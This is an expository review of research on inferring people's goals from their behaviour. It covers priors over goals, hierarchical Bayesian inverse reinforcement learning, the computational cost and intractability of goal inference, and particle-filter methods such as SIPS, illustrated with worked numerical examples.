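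The search produced 2,000 games, and half of them scored above the median human game. When 100 people rated a selection, their ratings showed no reliable difference between human games and generated games of the same types. Generated games of new types scored about 1.4 points lower than human games on a five-point scale of human likeness. The raters didn't agree very well with one another, so small differences could have gone undetected.

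Sampling programs from the language's grammar alone did much worse. The grammar builds a program through a series of random choices, so longer programs, which need more choices, tend to be less probable. This result suggests that a preference for short programs isn't enough to pick out human goals. For example, program length doesn't explain why nobody chose "stack the balls".

Davidson and colleagues propose using goal programs as a prior for goal inference, but they haven't tested this. Their score ranks programs but isn't a probability, so someone would first have to calibrate it. It also favours typical games, since higher scores went with lower ratings for creativity, and it would probably rate the car park goal as very unlikely. Some goals may not fit the format at all, such as "I want to do well in school", which Davidson and colleagues aren't sure how to write as a program.

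*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) puts the prior on programs that describe how a person acts and combine the goal with the planner. Such a program can be enough to predict the person's next action, but it need not state separately what they want.

### Learning the prior from other people

Some tasks come with a ready-made prior. If someone is spelling a word with toy blocks, for example, the observer can look up how common each word is. For most goals, the observer has to learn the prior by watching other people.

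The observer needs to learn how much people differ as well as what they want on average. For example, suppose that in each of two towns, half of all morning walks end at the station and half at the café. In one town, each person always goes to the same place, and in the other, each person tosses a coin every morning. A newcomer goes to the station on Monday. In the town of fixed habits, the observer should be nearly certain that she will go there again on Tuesday. In the town of coin-tossers, he should still put the chance at 50%.

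A hierarchical Bayesian model can learn this difference. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) gives each person their own reward function and β, drawn from distributions that the whole population shares. The observer starts with a prior over those distributions and learns more about them from each person he watches, which helps him interpret the next person.

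Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf find the Boltzmann rule awkward and hard to justify, so they also offer a version without it. Like the method in the two-neighbours example, this version assumes only a limit on how badly people choose, but it puts a prior on the limit instead of fixing it. It first infers a person's policy from her actions. For each possible limit, it gives equal weight to every reward function under which that policy falls within the limit, and then it averages over the limits. If small limits are more probable, the idea that the neighbours don't care about the square loses some probability but is not ruled out.

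The Boltzmann version was tested on simulated people in random environments, with one 50-step record per person, against an earlier method that assumed everybody had the same reward function. With 20 people, both methods found reward functions that led to better behaviour than the people's own, but the Boltzmann version, which gave each person a separate reward function, did better. As the number of people grew, it improved further while the earlier method slowly got worse. The simulated people came from a shared distribution of the kind the Boltzmann version assumes, so the test favoured it.

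A shared prior can also reduce the number of decisions needed to favor a hierarchical model. In the example with bits, suppose 40 of the hierarchical model's 60 bits describe landmarks that everyone in town uses as subgoals. An observer of 20 people has to state those 40 bits only once, which adds 2 bits per person to the remaining 20. The hierarchical model then needs 22 bits per person and overtakes the flat one after the fourth decision rather than the eightieth.

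*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) also infers policies first and rewards afterwards, combining records from several groups of agents. It estimates both how much each agent cares about the others and what it wants for itself. The method assumes that the two are unrelated, which may not be true of people.

### How much do people's priors agree?

Zhi-Xuan hoped that people in similar cultures have similar enough priors over goals to make goal inference practical. In the bedroom games, strangers invented goals out of many of the same parts, which gives this some support. But they were all inventing games for the same room, so the overlap is only weak evidence about whether they agree on what people want from a job or a marriage.

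Some assumptions seem to be shared well beyond one culture. *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication* reports that people treat rare and repetitive movements as attempts to communicate, and that the Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon, have the same intuitions. This is good evidence that people share an idea of how movement reveals goals, but it covers only the distinction between communicating and doing something else.

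Other experiments have studied observers who differ from the person they are interpreting. In *A cross-cultural examination of bi-directional mentalising in autistic and non-autistic adults*, Schuster, Okamoto and colleagues (2025) asked 97 adults in Britain and Japan to act out words such as "surprising" by moving two triangles on a touchscreen, then to interpret one another's animations. In Britain, non-autistic people were worse at interpreting animations by autistic people, as in an earlier study. The researchers found no such difference in Japan, and suspect that the task doesn't carry over well between cultures.

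The British result may arise because people use their own movements as a guide. *Kinematics and observer-animator kinematic similarity predict mental state attribution* found that observers interpret an animation better when they move like the person who made it. The difficulty would then come from a mismatch between two people rather than a deficit in one of them. However, the British participants had the same trouble with words for plain actions, so the mismatch may lie in reading movement rather than in reading minds. Neither study directly tests priors over goals.

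Sometimes the right goal is not among those the observer considers. *From Theory of Mind to Theory of Environment* (2026) distinguishes inferring familiar goals from inferring unfamiliar ones, and uses posting mail as an example. To someone who has never heard of a postal service, no familiar goal explains why a person would put a letter in a box and walk away. The paper proposes that people handle such cases by imagining an environment in which the action would make sense. Since every culture has many customs like this, people must often have to learn goals they couldn't have guessed.

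A learned prior can misjudge an unusual person even when her goal is among the candidates. Suppose 999 walkers in 1,000 want the station, and the observer uses this as his prior at the junction. A woman sets off for the café. With β at 1, each step makes the café 7.4 times as likely relative to the station. The observer gives the café a probability of only 0.29 after three steps and 0.75 after four. The café is five blocks away, so a system that acted on his best guess would be wrong for more than half of her walk.

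This prior is still excellent on average, because it is right about the other 999 people from the start. A loss that averages prediction error over the population will therefore favour it, although nearly all of the error falls on the few people who want something unusual.

Reserving some probability for new goals helps, but the Chinese restaurant process reserves less as the observer sees more people. With α = 1, it gives a previously unseen goal a probability of 0.1% after 1,000 people. A Pitman–Yor prior with d = 0.5 would still reserve about 2% if those people had 40 different goals. Under either prior, the possible new goals have to come from the language in which the observer describes goals, and a language built from one group's games or errands may have no short way to describe what someone outside the group wants.

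## How fast does the cost of inference grow with the hypothesis space?

A few lines of mathematics can define a prior over billions of goals, but the observer still has to work out what a person with each goal would do. The amount of computation this takes depends on how many human models there are, how much planning the observer simulates for each one, and how many steps of behaviour the observer has to explain.

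### Counting the work

Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, give a simple formula for people who plan on a limited budget. Their simulated person revises her plan before every action, using at most B search operations, and then chooses by the Boltzmann rule. To judge one goal, the observer repeats this for all T steps of the record, which takes up to B × T operations. Judging G goals takes G times as many:

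cost = O(G × B × T)

The O means the amount of computation grows no faster than this product, apart from a constant factor. If the observer tries each of K planners with every goal, the computation becomes O(K × G × B × T).

Steiner worries that an environment complicated enough to make people take shortcuts would also be too complicated for the observer. The budget B partly addresses this, because if the woman does only 100 search operations before each action, the observer needs only 100 to imitate her. But he also has to know which shortcuts she takes, and if he doesn't, K grows.

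Some features of a planner take much less computation to vary than others. At the junction, the Q-values assume that the woman makes the best choices later, so they don't depend on β. The observer can plan once and then try ten values of β with almost no extra computation. A new discount rate or a false belief changes the Q-values, so he has to plan again. The numbers of options for these features also multiply. With two kinds of discounter, ten discount rates and ten shops that she may or may not believe to be open, there are 2 × 10 × 2¹⁰ = 20,480 planners.

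The table applies the formula to hypothesis spaces of different sizes. It assumes a 20-step record and a computer that does a million search operations per second. B is 100, the value that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used in an experiment where observers guessed which word someone was spelling with toy blocks.

| Hypothesis space | Human models | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five goals and three planners | 15 | 30,000 | 0.03 seconds |
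| All the words that one set of blocks can spell | 807 | 1.6 million | 1.6 seconds |
| Cundy and Filan's taxi rewards | 68,406 | 137 million | 2.3 minutes |
| The same rewards with 697 possible sets of skills | 48 million | 95 billion | 26 hours |
| One goal and 150 skills, each of which the person may or may not have | 1.4 × 10⁴⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁴⁸ | 9 × 10³⁴ years |

Steiner asked how many orders of magnitude a richer space would add. Going from 15 models to 48 million adds about six and a half, which a large enough computer could handle, but going to the last row adds 44, which is too many for any computer.

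The formula is linear in G, but G can grow very quickly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that 9 to 11 lettered blocks can spell 150 to 800 English words.

### Known skills and unknown skills

Hierarchical planning seems to make inference take much more computation. A 20-step path has 19 points between steps, and the person may or may not have made a new choice at each one, so there are 2¹⁹ = 524,288 ways to divide the path.

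Cundy and Filan list every option sequence that fits the path, so they had to leave out the longest Wikispeedia games. They considered dropping unlikely sequences, but this would require great confidence in the human model, since a sequence that looks unlikely under a wrong model may be the true one.

If the observer knows which options the person has, he doesn't need the list. The path contains only 210 different stretches (20 of one step, 19 of two steps, and so on up to one of 20), and the half-million divisions use the same stretches over and over. A standard technique called dynamic programming takes advantage of this. Let F(j) be the total probability of all the ways in which she could have produced the first j steps and then be ready for a new choice. Start with F(0) = 1 and work forwards:

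F(j) = Σ F(i) × P(o|sᵢ) × P(steps i+1 to j | o)

The sum runs over every earlier point i and every option o. The last factor is the probability that option o, started in state sᵢ, produces exactly those steps and then stops. F(T), the value at the end of the path, is the likelihood used in Bayes' rule. The method works because her next choice depends only on her current state, not on which options brought her there.

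Take the woman who lives three blocks from the station and has one skill, which starts at her door. Her first single step has probability 0.318 and each later one 0.799, so F(1) = 0.318 and F(2) = 0.318 × 0.799 = 0.254. She can complete the third step in two ways, with another single step or by having used the skill from the start:

F(3) = 0.254 × 0.799 + 0.554 = 0.757

This is the same total as listing the two explanations separately, but the saving appears on longer paths. A 20-step path has 210 stretches, so 150 multi-step options need at most 150 × 210 = 31,500 terms. A 100-step path has 5,050 stretches but can be divided into stretches in about 6 × 10²⁹ ways.

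Cundy and Filan's procedure already works through the path in the right order, so adding up probabilities instead of storing sequences would be a small change. The exponential growth comes from storing the sequences, which hierarchical planning doesn't require. The observer still has to calculate the Q-values for each reward function first, and in Wikispeedia this planning was by far the most computationally demanding part of predicting a player's target.

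Unknown skills are much harder to handle. The Boltzmann rule compares each option with all the others, so having a skill changes the probability of even those choices in which the person doesn't use it. The observer therefore can't consider each stretch of behavior separately, and has to redo the calculation for every set of skills the person might have.

A deterministic policy picks one action in each state, so with |A| actions and |S| states there are |A|^|S| policies. In a 5-by-5 grid with four directions, that is 4²⁵, or about 10¹⁵. (Cundy and Filan print the formula as |S|^|A|, which would give only 390,625.) A person's set of skills can include or leave out each policy, so there are 2 to the power of 4²⁵ possible sets, a number with about 340 trillion digits.

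If each skill is the best route to one of the 25 squares, the number of sets falls to 2²⁵, or about 34 million. Cundy and Filan's short list of possible skills reduces it to 697. Nearly all of this reduction comes from assumptions about people's skills, and a faster algorithm can't replace those assumptions.

### Sampling instead of listing

If a reward can be any number, the observer can't list all the reward functions, but can sample them, drawing the more probable ones more often. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) introduced PolicyWalk, a method that does this by taking a random walk through the possible reward functions.

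PolicyWalk starts with a random reward function and finds the best policy for it. It then makes a small change to the rewards and compares the posterior probabilities before and after. If the new reward function is more probable, the walk moves there. If it is only 0.4 times as probable, the walk moves there with probability 0.4 and otherwise stays where it is. Because the method uses only the ratio of the two probabilities, it never has to add up the probabilities of all reward functions. After many moves, the average of the reward functions visited estimates the posterior mean.

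Each comparison needs the Q-values for a new reward function, which in principle means planning from scratch. PolicyWalk avoids much of this work by keeping the old policy, whose Q-values are easy to update when the rewards change. If no action in any state now has a higher Q-value than the policy's action, the policy is still optimal. Otherwise, PolicyWalk plans again starting from the old policy, which usually takes only a few rounds.

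On the street with the junction, suppose the station is worth 7 and the walk varies the café's value. While that value is between 3 and 5, the best direction is the same at every corner, so the method can keep the old policy. Once the café is worth more than 5, someone one block to the right of the junction should go to the café instead of the station, and the method has to revise the policy.

Ramachandran and Amir tested PolicyWalk on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, where it recovered rewards and good policies more accurately than an earlier method by Ng and Russell. They also proved that the number of moves needed to come within ε of the true posterior grows only as N² log(1/ε), where N is the number of states.

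The proof needs a uniform prior and a maximum reward that shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Ramachandran and Amir say the second condition isn't really a restriction, because multiplying every reward by the same number afterwards leaves the best policy unchanged. But under the Boltzmann rule, smaller rewards also make a person's choices more random, so her behaviour reveals less about what she wants. The observer could assume a higher β to compensate, but the limit in the proof contains the factor

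exp(4βNR / (1 − γ))

where R is the largest possible reward. Unless β × R shrinks as N grows, this factor grows exponentially with the number of states. PolicyWalk may still be fast in practice, but the theorem guarantees it only when each action is weak evidence.

Planning becomes the bottleneck in larger problems. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that training a neural network to estimate Q-values can easily take hours and that a sampler would have to repeat this training thousands of times. At two hours each, 5,000 training runs would take more than a year.

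### Working backwards from Q-values

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) reviews several ways to reduce this computation. Michini and How (2012) considered only the most relevant states and actions. Mandyam and colleagues (2023) solved the planning problem for many reward functions and used the results to estimate how rewards and behaviour are related, but this works only for very small problems.

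A more effective idea is to guess the Q-values first and calculate the rewards from them. For someone who expects to make the best choices later on, the two are related by

R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ × (expected best Q-value in the next state)

When the woman at the junction wants the station, turning left has a Q-value of 2 and the best Q-value at the next corner is 3. With no discounting, the reward for walking that block is 2 − 3 = −1. Computing a reward from Q-values takes one subtraction, whereas computing Q-values from rewards requires planning the whole route. For this reason, ValueWalk, the method in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), does its random walk mainly over Q-values.

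ValueWalk still needs many samples. Chan and van der Schaar had already tried variational inference, which takes less computation because it adjusts the shape of a simple probability distribution until it roughly matches the posterior. But their method keeps only a single estimate of the Q-values, which Bajgar and colleagues say makes its posterior over rewards much too narrow. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried the method for choosing which demonstration to ask for next, but found its uncertainty estimates unreliable and went back to PolicyWalk and ValueWalk, running the sampler from scratch after every new demonstration.

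Bajgar and colleagues' own method, QVIRL, combines the two ideas. It uses a neural network to represent a distribution over Q-values, including how they vary together, and converts this into a distribution over rewards. They tested it on grids, Lunar Lander, a driving simulator and two Atari games, and say it is the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw pixels.

QVIRL trades some accuracy for speed by using approximations. It represents uncertainty with normal distributions, but the maximum of several normally distributed quantities isn't normally distributed, so the method substitutes a normal distribution that is close. It also approximates the Boltzmann likelihood.

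These methods reduce the planning cost for each reward function, but they assume that everyone uses the same planner. The subtraction above doesn't hold for a hyperbolic discounter such as Alice, who wrongly expects to walk past the doughnuts. A researcher who includes many planners needs a similar shortcut for each one, or has to simulate the planning.

### When the number of goals explodes

Even if each hypothesis takes little compute to check, there may be too many of them, because people often pursue several goals at once. A woman walking to the station may also want to buy bread and post a letter. With 20 possible errands, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, and each additional errand doubles the number.

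In *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference*, Blokpoel and colleagues (2013) studied whether a cleverer algorithm could avoid this explosion. In their version of inverse planning, a Bayesian network links goals, actions and states of the world by probabilities, and the observer has to find the most probable combination of goals. They proved that this problem is intractable (NP-hard) in general. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

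*Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable* (Zeppi and Blokpoel, 2017) compares two growth rates for a problem of size 50. A hypothetical computer finishes in 25 milliseconds if the work grows as the square of the problem size, but takes about 357 years if the work doubles with each extra unit of size.

An intractable problem can become tractable when some feature of it stays small. Blokpoel and colleagues looked at five such features. They counted a restriction as successful if computation time grew polynomially with everything except the restricted features, however fast it grew with those.

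| Feature | What it means for the woman's errands |
|---|---|
| Number of goals | How many separate things she may be trying to do |
| Values per goal | How many possibilities there are for each, such as which bakery |
| Observed actions | How many of her steps the observer sees |
| Available actions | How many moves she can choose from at each corner |
| Ambiguity | How far the best explanation falls short of certainty |

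The problem becomes tractable if there are few goals with few values each, or if there are few values per goal and little ambiguity. No single restriction is known to be enough. Limiting the observed and available actions doesn't make the problem tractable, even combined with a limit on either the number of goals or the values per goal. So interpreting a short walk through simple streets can still be intractable if the walker could have enough different reasons for it.

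Nakahashi and colleagues' warehouse is an easy case. Each of its three rows is a goal with four possible values (one of three items, or none). Excluding the case where all three are "none" leaves 4³ − 1 = 63 possibilities, which a computer can check one by one. A man tidying a house is much harder to interpret. If each of 30 objects could belong in any of ten places, there are 10³⁰ possible arrangements. The observer then needs the man's behaviour to make one arrangement much more probable than the rest, so that a search can abandon most of the others early.

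A richer hypothesis space makes both conditions harder to meet. It adds values for each goal and also adds competing explanations, as the possibility of a mistaken belief did at the junction.

### When the person wants to be understood

Someone who deliberately shows what they want may be easier to interpret. In *Intentional communication*, van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues (2011) extend the analysis to cases such as a driver who signals to another driver that his lights are off, while also trying to drive safely and stay on his route. They separate what the sender wants to communicate from his practical goals.

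The receiver's problem is also NP-hard in general. It becomes tractable if the sender has few practical goals and either few things to communicate or a clear way of communicating them. A clear signal isn't enough on its own, because the receiver has to interpret it against every combination of practical goals the sender might have, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of goals. This suggests that someone who wants to teach a system her goals should demonstrate them one at a time, without pursuing other practical goals at the same time.

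The sender's problem is even harder, because to choose a good signal he has to predict how the receiver will interpret each sequence of actions he might perform. Van Rooij and colleagues prove that this is tractable if the sequence is short and he has few goals of each kind. Having few goals isn't enough if the sequence is long, so a long demonstration may be hard to design even when it would be easy to understand.

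### Why approximation isn't enough

According to *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, 2011), finding a nearly best explanation is NP-hard, as is finding the best one. Finding an explanation whose probability is at least q is also NP-hard, for any q between 0 and 1.

These theorems are about the worst case. Kwisthout and colleagues accept that approximate methods often run fast and work well, but say they can do so only on problems with some special structure. A researcher who reports a fast method should therefore try to identify that structure, because the method may fail on problems without it.

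The meaning of "approximate" also matters. Kwisthout and van Rooij (2013), in *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference*, distinguish three. An approximate answer could be almost as probable as the best one, closely resemble it, or have a high chance of being exactly the best one. Suppose the best explanation of a walk is that the woman wants bread, stamps and a train. The explanation that she wants bread, stamps and a bus resembles this one, though it may be much less probable. Another explanation, that she is avoiding her landlord, may be almost as probable as the best one while having nothing in common with it. Resemblance is probably more useful to a system that is trying to help her, because an answer like the first would get two of her three errands right.

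Sampling is meant to give the third kind of approximation. Kwisthout and van Rooij describe an algorithm that guesses the unobserved circumstances at random, finds the best explanation given each guess, and takes a majority vote. If 90% of guesses lead to the same explanation, a majority vote over five guesses picks it 99% of the time. If two explanations compete and one wins for only 51% of guesses, the same reliability takes about 13,500 votes. For some problems, the number of votes needed grows exponentially with the number of unobserved circumstances.

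The algorithm is tractable when three things are small. The first is the chance that two random guesses lead to different explanations. Another is the number of values each variable can take, c. The third is the treewidth w, which measures how far the connections in the network are from being local. With n variables, each vote takes time proportional to

cʷ × n

For 100 yes-or-no variables, this is 800 if w is 3 and about 107 billion if w is 30. Treewidth tends to be high if every errand affects every other, and low if each affects only one or two others, for example if buying bread affects only whether someone posts a letter on the same street.

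Exact inference is tractable when treewidth is low and each variable has few values. Kwisthout (2016) notes in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* that researchers know less about which restrictions help approximate inference.

### Does human speed show that it can be done?

Zhi-Xuan was encouraged by how easily people infer one another's goals. If the general problem is intractable, people can't be solving it in full, so either the situations they face have some helpful structure or they are doing something else. Levy (2025), in *Approximating Bayes?*, questions the common claim that the mind approximates Bayesian inference, and finds problems with each of three things it could mean. If people's quick judgements aren't approximate Bayesian inference at all, their speed is little evidence of how fast a Bayesian system could be.

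Shared culture could plausibly provide helpful structure, as Zhi-Xuan also mentioned. Zeppi and Blokpoel examine a version of this idea, that imitation, teaching and social norms make people's minds alike and therefore easier to read. They agree that culture could reduce ambiguity by tying certain actions to certain goals, and that it could limit how many goals people pursue at once. But both known routes to tractability also need few values per goal. Two people can share all their possible goals and still have far too many to check, and Zeppi and Blokpoel find no cultural process that would guarantee few values per goal.

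Zeppi and Blokpoel suggest that some other mental process may pick out the few relevant goals before the inference begins. They add that this would mean solving the problem of relevance, which is itself notoriously hard.

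## Can goals be inferred without testing every one?

An observer with too many human models to check can save work by planning less for each goal or by considering only goals that seem relevant. Zeppi and Blokpoel suggested that people must do the second. An MIT group that includes Zhi-Xuan tried the first approach in 2020 and added the second in 2024.

### Planning no further than the person does

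*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a person as someone who plans a few steps, takes them, and then plans some more. Someone setting off for the station, for example, rarely works out the whole journey before leaving. Because her plan covers only the next few steps, an observer doesn't have to work out in advance what she would do in every situation for every goal.

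In the model, a person who reaches the end of her plan, or meets something the plan didn't foresee, searches for a new one. She imagines one situation after another and scores each by

f = cost of getting there + estimated cost from there to the goal

The chance that she explores a situation next is proportional to exp(−f/γ), where γ sets how random her search is. When γ is 0.1, a situation that looks one step worse than another is about 22,000 times less likely to be explored next. She stops searching when she finds the goal or uses up her budget, which varies at random and averages 38 situations. She then heads for the last situation she explored.

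A planner like this can fail permanently. In a game called Doors, Keys & Gems, a character walks through a maze to fetch one of three gems, and each key opens only one door. In one example, the character wants a blue gem behind two doors. It uses its key on the first door, which brings it closer to the gem, and then can't open the second.

The observer's algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), is a particle filter, which means that it keeps a limited set of weighted guesses and updates them as observations arrive. Each guess, or particle, consists of a goal and a plan so far. The observer draws the goals from his prior, gives every particle the same weight, and repeats three steps:

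1. He extends any plan that doesn't yet reach the current moment. The other plans need no work.
2. He compares where each plan puts the person with where she actually is, and multiplies the particle's weight by the probability of that observation.
3. If a few particles hold most of the weight, he draws a new set from the old one in proportion to the weights. This copies the likely guesses and drops the unlikely ones.

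In the experiments, the second step heavily penalizes plans that don't match the person's position. The observer allows for an error of about a quarter of a square, so a plan that is one square out counts for about 3,000 times less than one that matches exactly. A few observations can therefore settle which goal she has. They can also eliminate the right goal if none of the plans drawn for it matches her path. An optional step called rejuvenation guards against this. It tries giving some particles a goal close to where she is now, or a new plan from about the point where the old one went wrong.

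*Goal inference with Rao-Blackwellized Particle Filters* (2025) reduces the computation for moving agents in another way, by replacing part of the random sampling with a Kalman filter, a standard formula for tracking a position. It also notes that the weighted average of the particles may fall outside every goal region. For example, if half the weight is on the station and half on the café, the average is the junction between them, which is not a goal.

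### Accuracy and speed

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested SIPS in 2020 on simulated agents in four domains. Two were the gem game and a taxi world with 125 states. In the third, Block Words, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. The fourth was a computer security problem with about 10³⁰ states, in which an attacker has one of 20 goals.

They compared SIPS with Bayesian IRL, which calculates a Boltzmann planner's values for each goal before observing any behaviour. Most of these domains have too many states for a full calculation, so one version used a random sample of states. Another version, the "oracle", was given the states the agents would visit. This information is unavailable in real use, but it makes the oracle a demanding benchmark. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the record, and the average computing time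 per step.

| Domain | Goals | SIPS | Bayesian IRL | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3 | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7.0 s |
| Block Words | 5 | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Intrusion Detection | 20 | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6.0 s |

SIPS was up to 180 times faster than ordinary Bayesian IRL, but that figure overstates its advantage. Bayesian IRL scored 33% with three goals and 5% with 20, no better than random guessing, so it had failed there. In the taxi world, which is small enough to solve completely, Bayesian IRL was faster and more accurate than SIPS. The two methods also ran on different computers and in different programming languages. The number of states each method visited is a fairer measure. In the gem game, SIPS visited about 2,100 and Bayesian IRL visited 250,000.

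A method from plan recognition research, which computes the best plan from the agent's current position to every goal at every step, was more accurate than SIPS. At the same point in the record, it ranked the true goal first at least as often in all four domains, but it took roughly two to twelve times as long per step. It also assumes that every goal is still within reach. In one of the failed attempts at the blue gem, it ended up rating all three gems equally likely. SIPS inferred the blue gem, because a short-sighted planner who wants that gem would use up the key in this way.

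This ability to recognise failure is the best reason to use SIPS, but the table hardly tests it, since most of the domains don't allow irreversible failures. The figures in the table also come from ten particles per goal without rejuvenation, while the demonstrations with failed plans used 30 particles per goal and rejuvenation, which the researchers found hard to tune and sometimes slow.

Two small studies involved people. In one, eight participants (five according to the supplement) watched ten gem hunts and judged the character's goal. Their average judgements correlated more closely with SIPS (0.89) than with the oracle (0.51). In the other, five people played the games themselves with goals the researchers had assigned. After three quarters of each attempt, SIPS ranked the true goal first 79% of the time with three gems and 73% with five words. Five players is a very small sample, but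 this study, like the Wikispeedia games, tests the method on real people whose goals are known.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues noted that SIPS considers a finite list of goals and treats each goal as final, so it can't represent someone as wanting one thing for the sake of another. They also noted that their test environments were fully predictable. They suggested that later versions should describe hierarchies of goals with grammars or programs.

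SIPS does less planning for each goal, but it still covers every goal on a finite list. This matters most when the hypothesis space is large. With ten particles per goal, 20 goals need 200 particles, and a million combinations of errands would need ten million.

### More kinds of mistake

People also misremember their goals and make slips, doing something other than what they planned. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds both kinds of mistake to the short-sighted planner. At each step, the person may confuse her goal with a similar one or correct an earlier confusion. She may also make a slip. In the versions that best matched people's judgements, the goal had a 20% chance of changing at each step, and the chance of a slip was 5%.

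In one example, an agent that wants to spell "pear" stacks "paer" and then corrects it. Human observers and the new model both infer the goal as soon as the four letters are in the tower, although the order is wrong. A Boltzmann model cannot represent a spelling mistake, so it gives more probability to words such as "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer" than "pear" does.

Alanqary and colleagues compared the model's inferences with the judgements of 18 people in the gem game and 27 in Block Words, after excluding a few who failed the checks. The correlations were 0.87 and 0.86, higher than for any version that left out one kind of mistake. But the full model wasn't best on every type of scene. When the agents only made mistakes in carrying out their actions, models that included only random action errors fitted slightly better. The plain Boltzmann model also did well on short-sighted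 plans in Block Words, probably because the agents backtracked by only one or two moves, which is easy to explain as noise.

Participants often couldn't say what had gone wrong. They noticed a mistake in 81% of the flawed gem hunts and 70% of the flawed block towers, but correctly identified slips of the hand only 20% of the time. So an observer may be able to infer the goal without reliably diagnosing the error. A particle filter can do this because particles with the same goal all add to that goal's probability, even if they contain different mistakes.

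Including these mistakes took more computation. Alanqary and colleagues used about 100 particles per goal and averaged ten runs, compared with ten per goal in the earlier speed tests. The extra particles sample combinations of mistakes, which are too numerous to list.

### Inferring how far someone plans

SIPS assumes that the researcher knows roughly how much people plan. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer the amount of planning along with the reward. In one of their examples, an agent prefers an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to find. When finding the way to the orange star takes more searching, the agent goes to the blue one, even though the best route to the orange star hasn't become any longer. A limited planning budget can explain this switch, but the Boltzmann rule can't, because it depends only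 on the value of each choice.

Since the observer doesn't know the budget b, he averages over the possibilities:

P(a|s) = Σ P(b) × P(a|s, b)

A single search can often cover many limits on how much a person plans, because many planners are "anytime" algorithms, which improve their answer step by step and can stop at any point. A search 20 moves deep has already produced the answers for depths 1 to 19. Running a separate search for each depth would take 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 rounds, whereas one search that keeps its intermediate answers takes 20. A researcher can therefore add all 20 planners to the hypothesis space with about as much computation as the deepest one needs. This doesn't work for very different planners, such as a naive and a sophisticated discounter, because neither one's answer is an intermediate step in computing the other's.

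Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on simulated agents that planned 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead in mazes with five exits. It predicted 44% of moves in new situations, against 20% for a Boltzmann model and 16% for a model that always searched 20 moves deep. It also recovered the agents' planning depths almost perfectly, and the researchers concluded that the remaining errors probably came entirely from the inferred rewards for the exits. The results are less encouraging for goal inference, because those rewards represent what the agents wanted, and because the agents followed the researchers' own model exactly.

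The gains on real people were much smaller. In a game where one player describes a colour and another picks it out, the method identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time when it fitted budgets by players' skill, compared with 83.9% for the Boltzmann version. When it fitted budgets by difficulty, it did slightly worse than the Boltzmann version. In chess, it predicted 44.2% of moves, against 43.8% for a rival that adjusted a different search setting. The inferred budgets make sense, since they rise with a chess player's rating and with the time allowed per move. But the model assumes that every chess player wants to win, so the chess results don't test whether the method can infer unknown goals.

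### Starting from what the person has already done

In 2024, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues proposed a way to reduce the number of goals to test, which none of the methods above does. People know from experience which subgoals go together, so seeing one completed suggests the overall goal. For example, someone who sees a person boil a kettle thinks of tea without first listing every use of hot water. Their open-ended version of SIPS uses such cues to propose a few goals, then checks them with inverse planning.

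The method was tested on Block Words without a list of possible goals. The subgoals are partial words, which a simple statistical model of spelling completes. The method usually starts from the tower the person has just added to, if those letters look like part of a word. Otherwise, it considers whether the person moved the last block to reach one underneath. If that doesn't yield a plausible guess, it picks another tower.

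Suppose the observer keeps N particles. After each action, the algorithm does the following:

1. It proposes N new goals, drawn from a distribution Q that depends on the current blocks and the latest action.
2. For each new goal, it simulates how the person would have planned from the beginning.
3. It gives each new goal a weight of P/Q. Here P is the probability of the goal together with everything the person has done, and Q is the probability of proposing that goal.
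4. It extends the plans for the goals it already had.
5. It multiplies the weights of those older goals by the probability of the latest action.
6. It resamples the whole collection, new and old, down to N particles.
7. It merges identical particles and adds up their weights.

Dividing by Q stops a goal from gaining weight just because it comes to mind easily. In the paper's example, someone puts the letter i on top of n and k, and the word "pink" comes to mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the algorithm proposes "pink" with probability 0.6 and "sink" with probability 0.2. Each word has a prior of 0.004, and the action has a probability of 0.5 under either. "Pink" gets a weight of 0.004 × 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.0033, and "sink" gets 0.004 × 0.5 / 0.2 = 0.01. The algorithm proposes "pink" three times as often, but each proposal counts a third as much, so on average neither word has an advantage.

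Next, the person puts t on top of p, which someone spelling "pink" would be unlikely to do. A method that only completes partial words would still suggest "pink", because "ink" is still stacked. Suppose t had been on top of s, so moving it helps spell "sink". If the move has a probability of 0.3 under "sink" and 0.01 under "pink", and the two words had equal weights before, the share of "pink" falls to 3%. Ignoring any new proposals, "pink" then has a 6% chance of surviving when the algorithm resamples two particles.

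The same word can come from several towers, so its total probability of being proposed is awkward to compute. The algorithm instead divides by the probability of the word given the one tower it started from, which gives the right weight on average.

### What the shortcut saves

Avoiding a test of every goal saves a lot of computation when there are many goals and the record is short. By the earlier formula, testing 807 words over 10 steps with a planning budget of 100 takes 807 × 100 × 10 = 807,000 search iterations.

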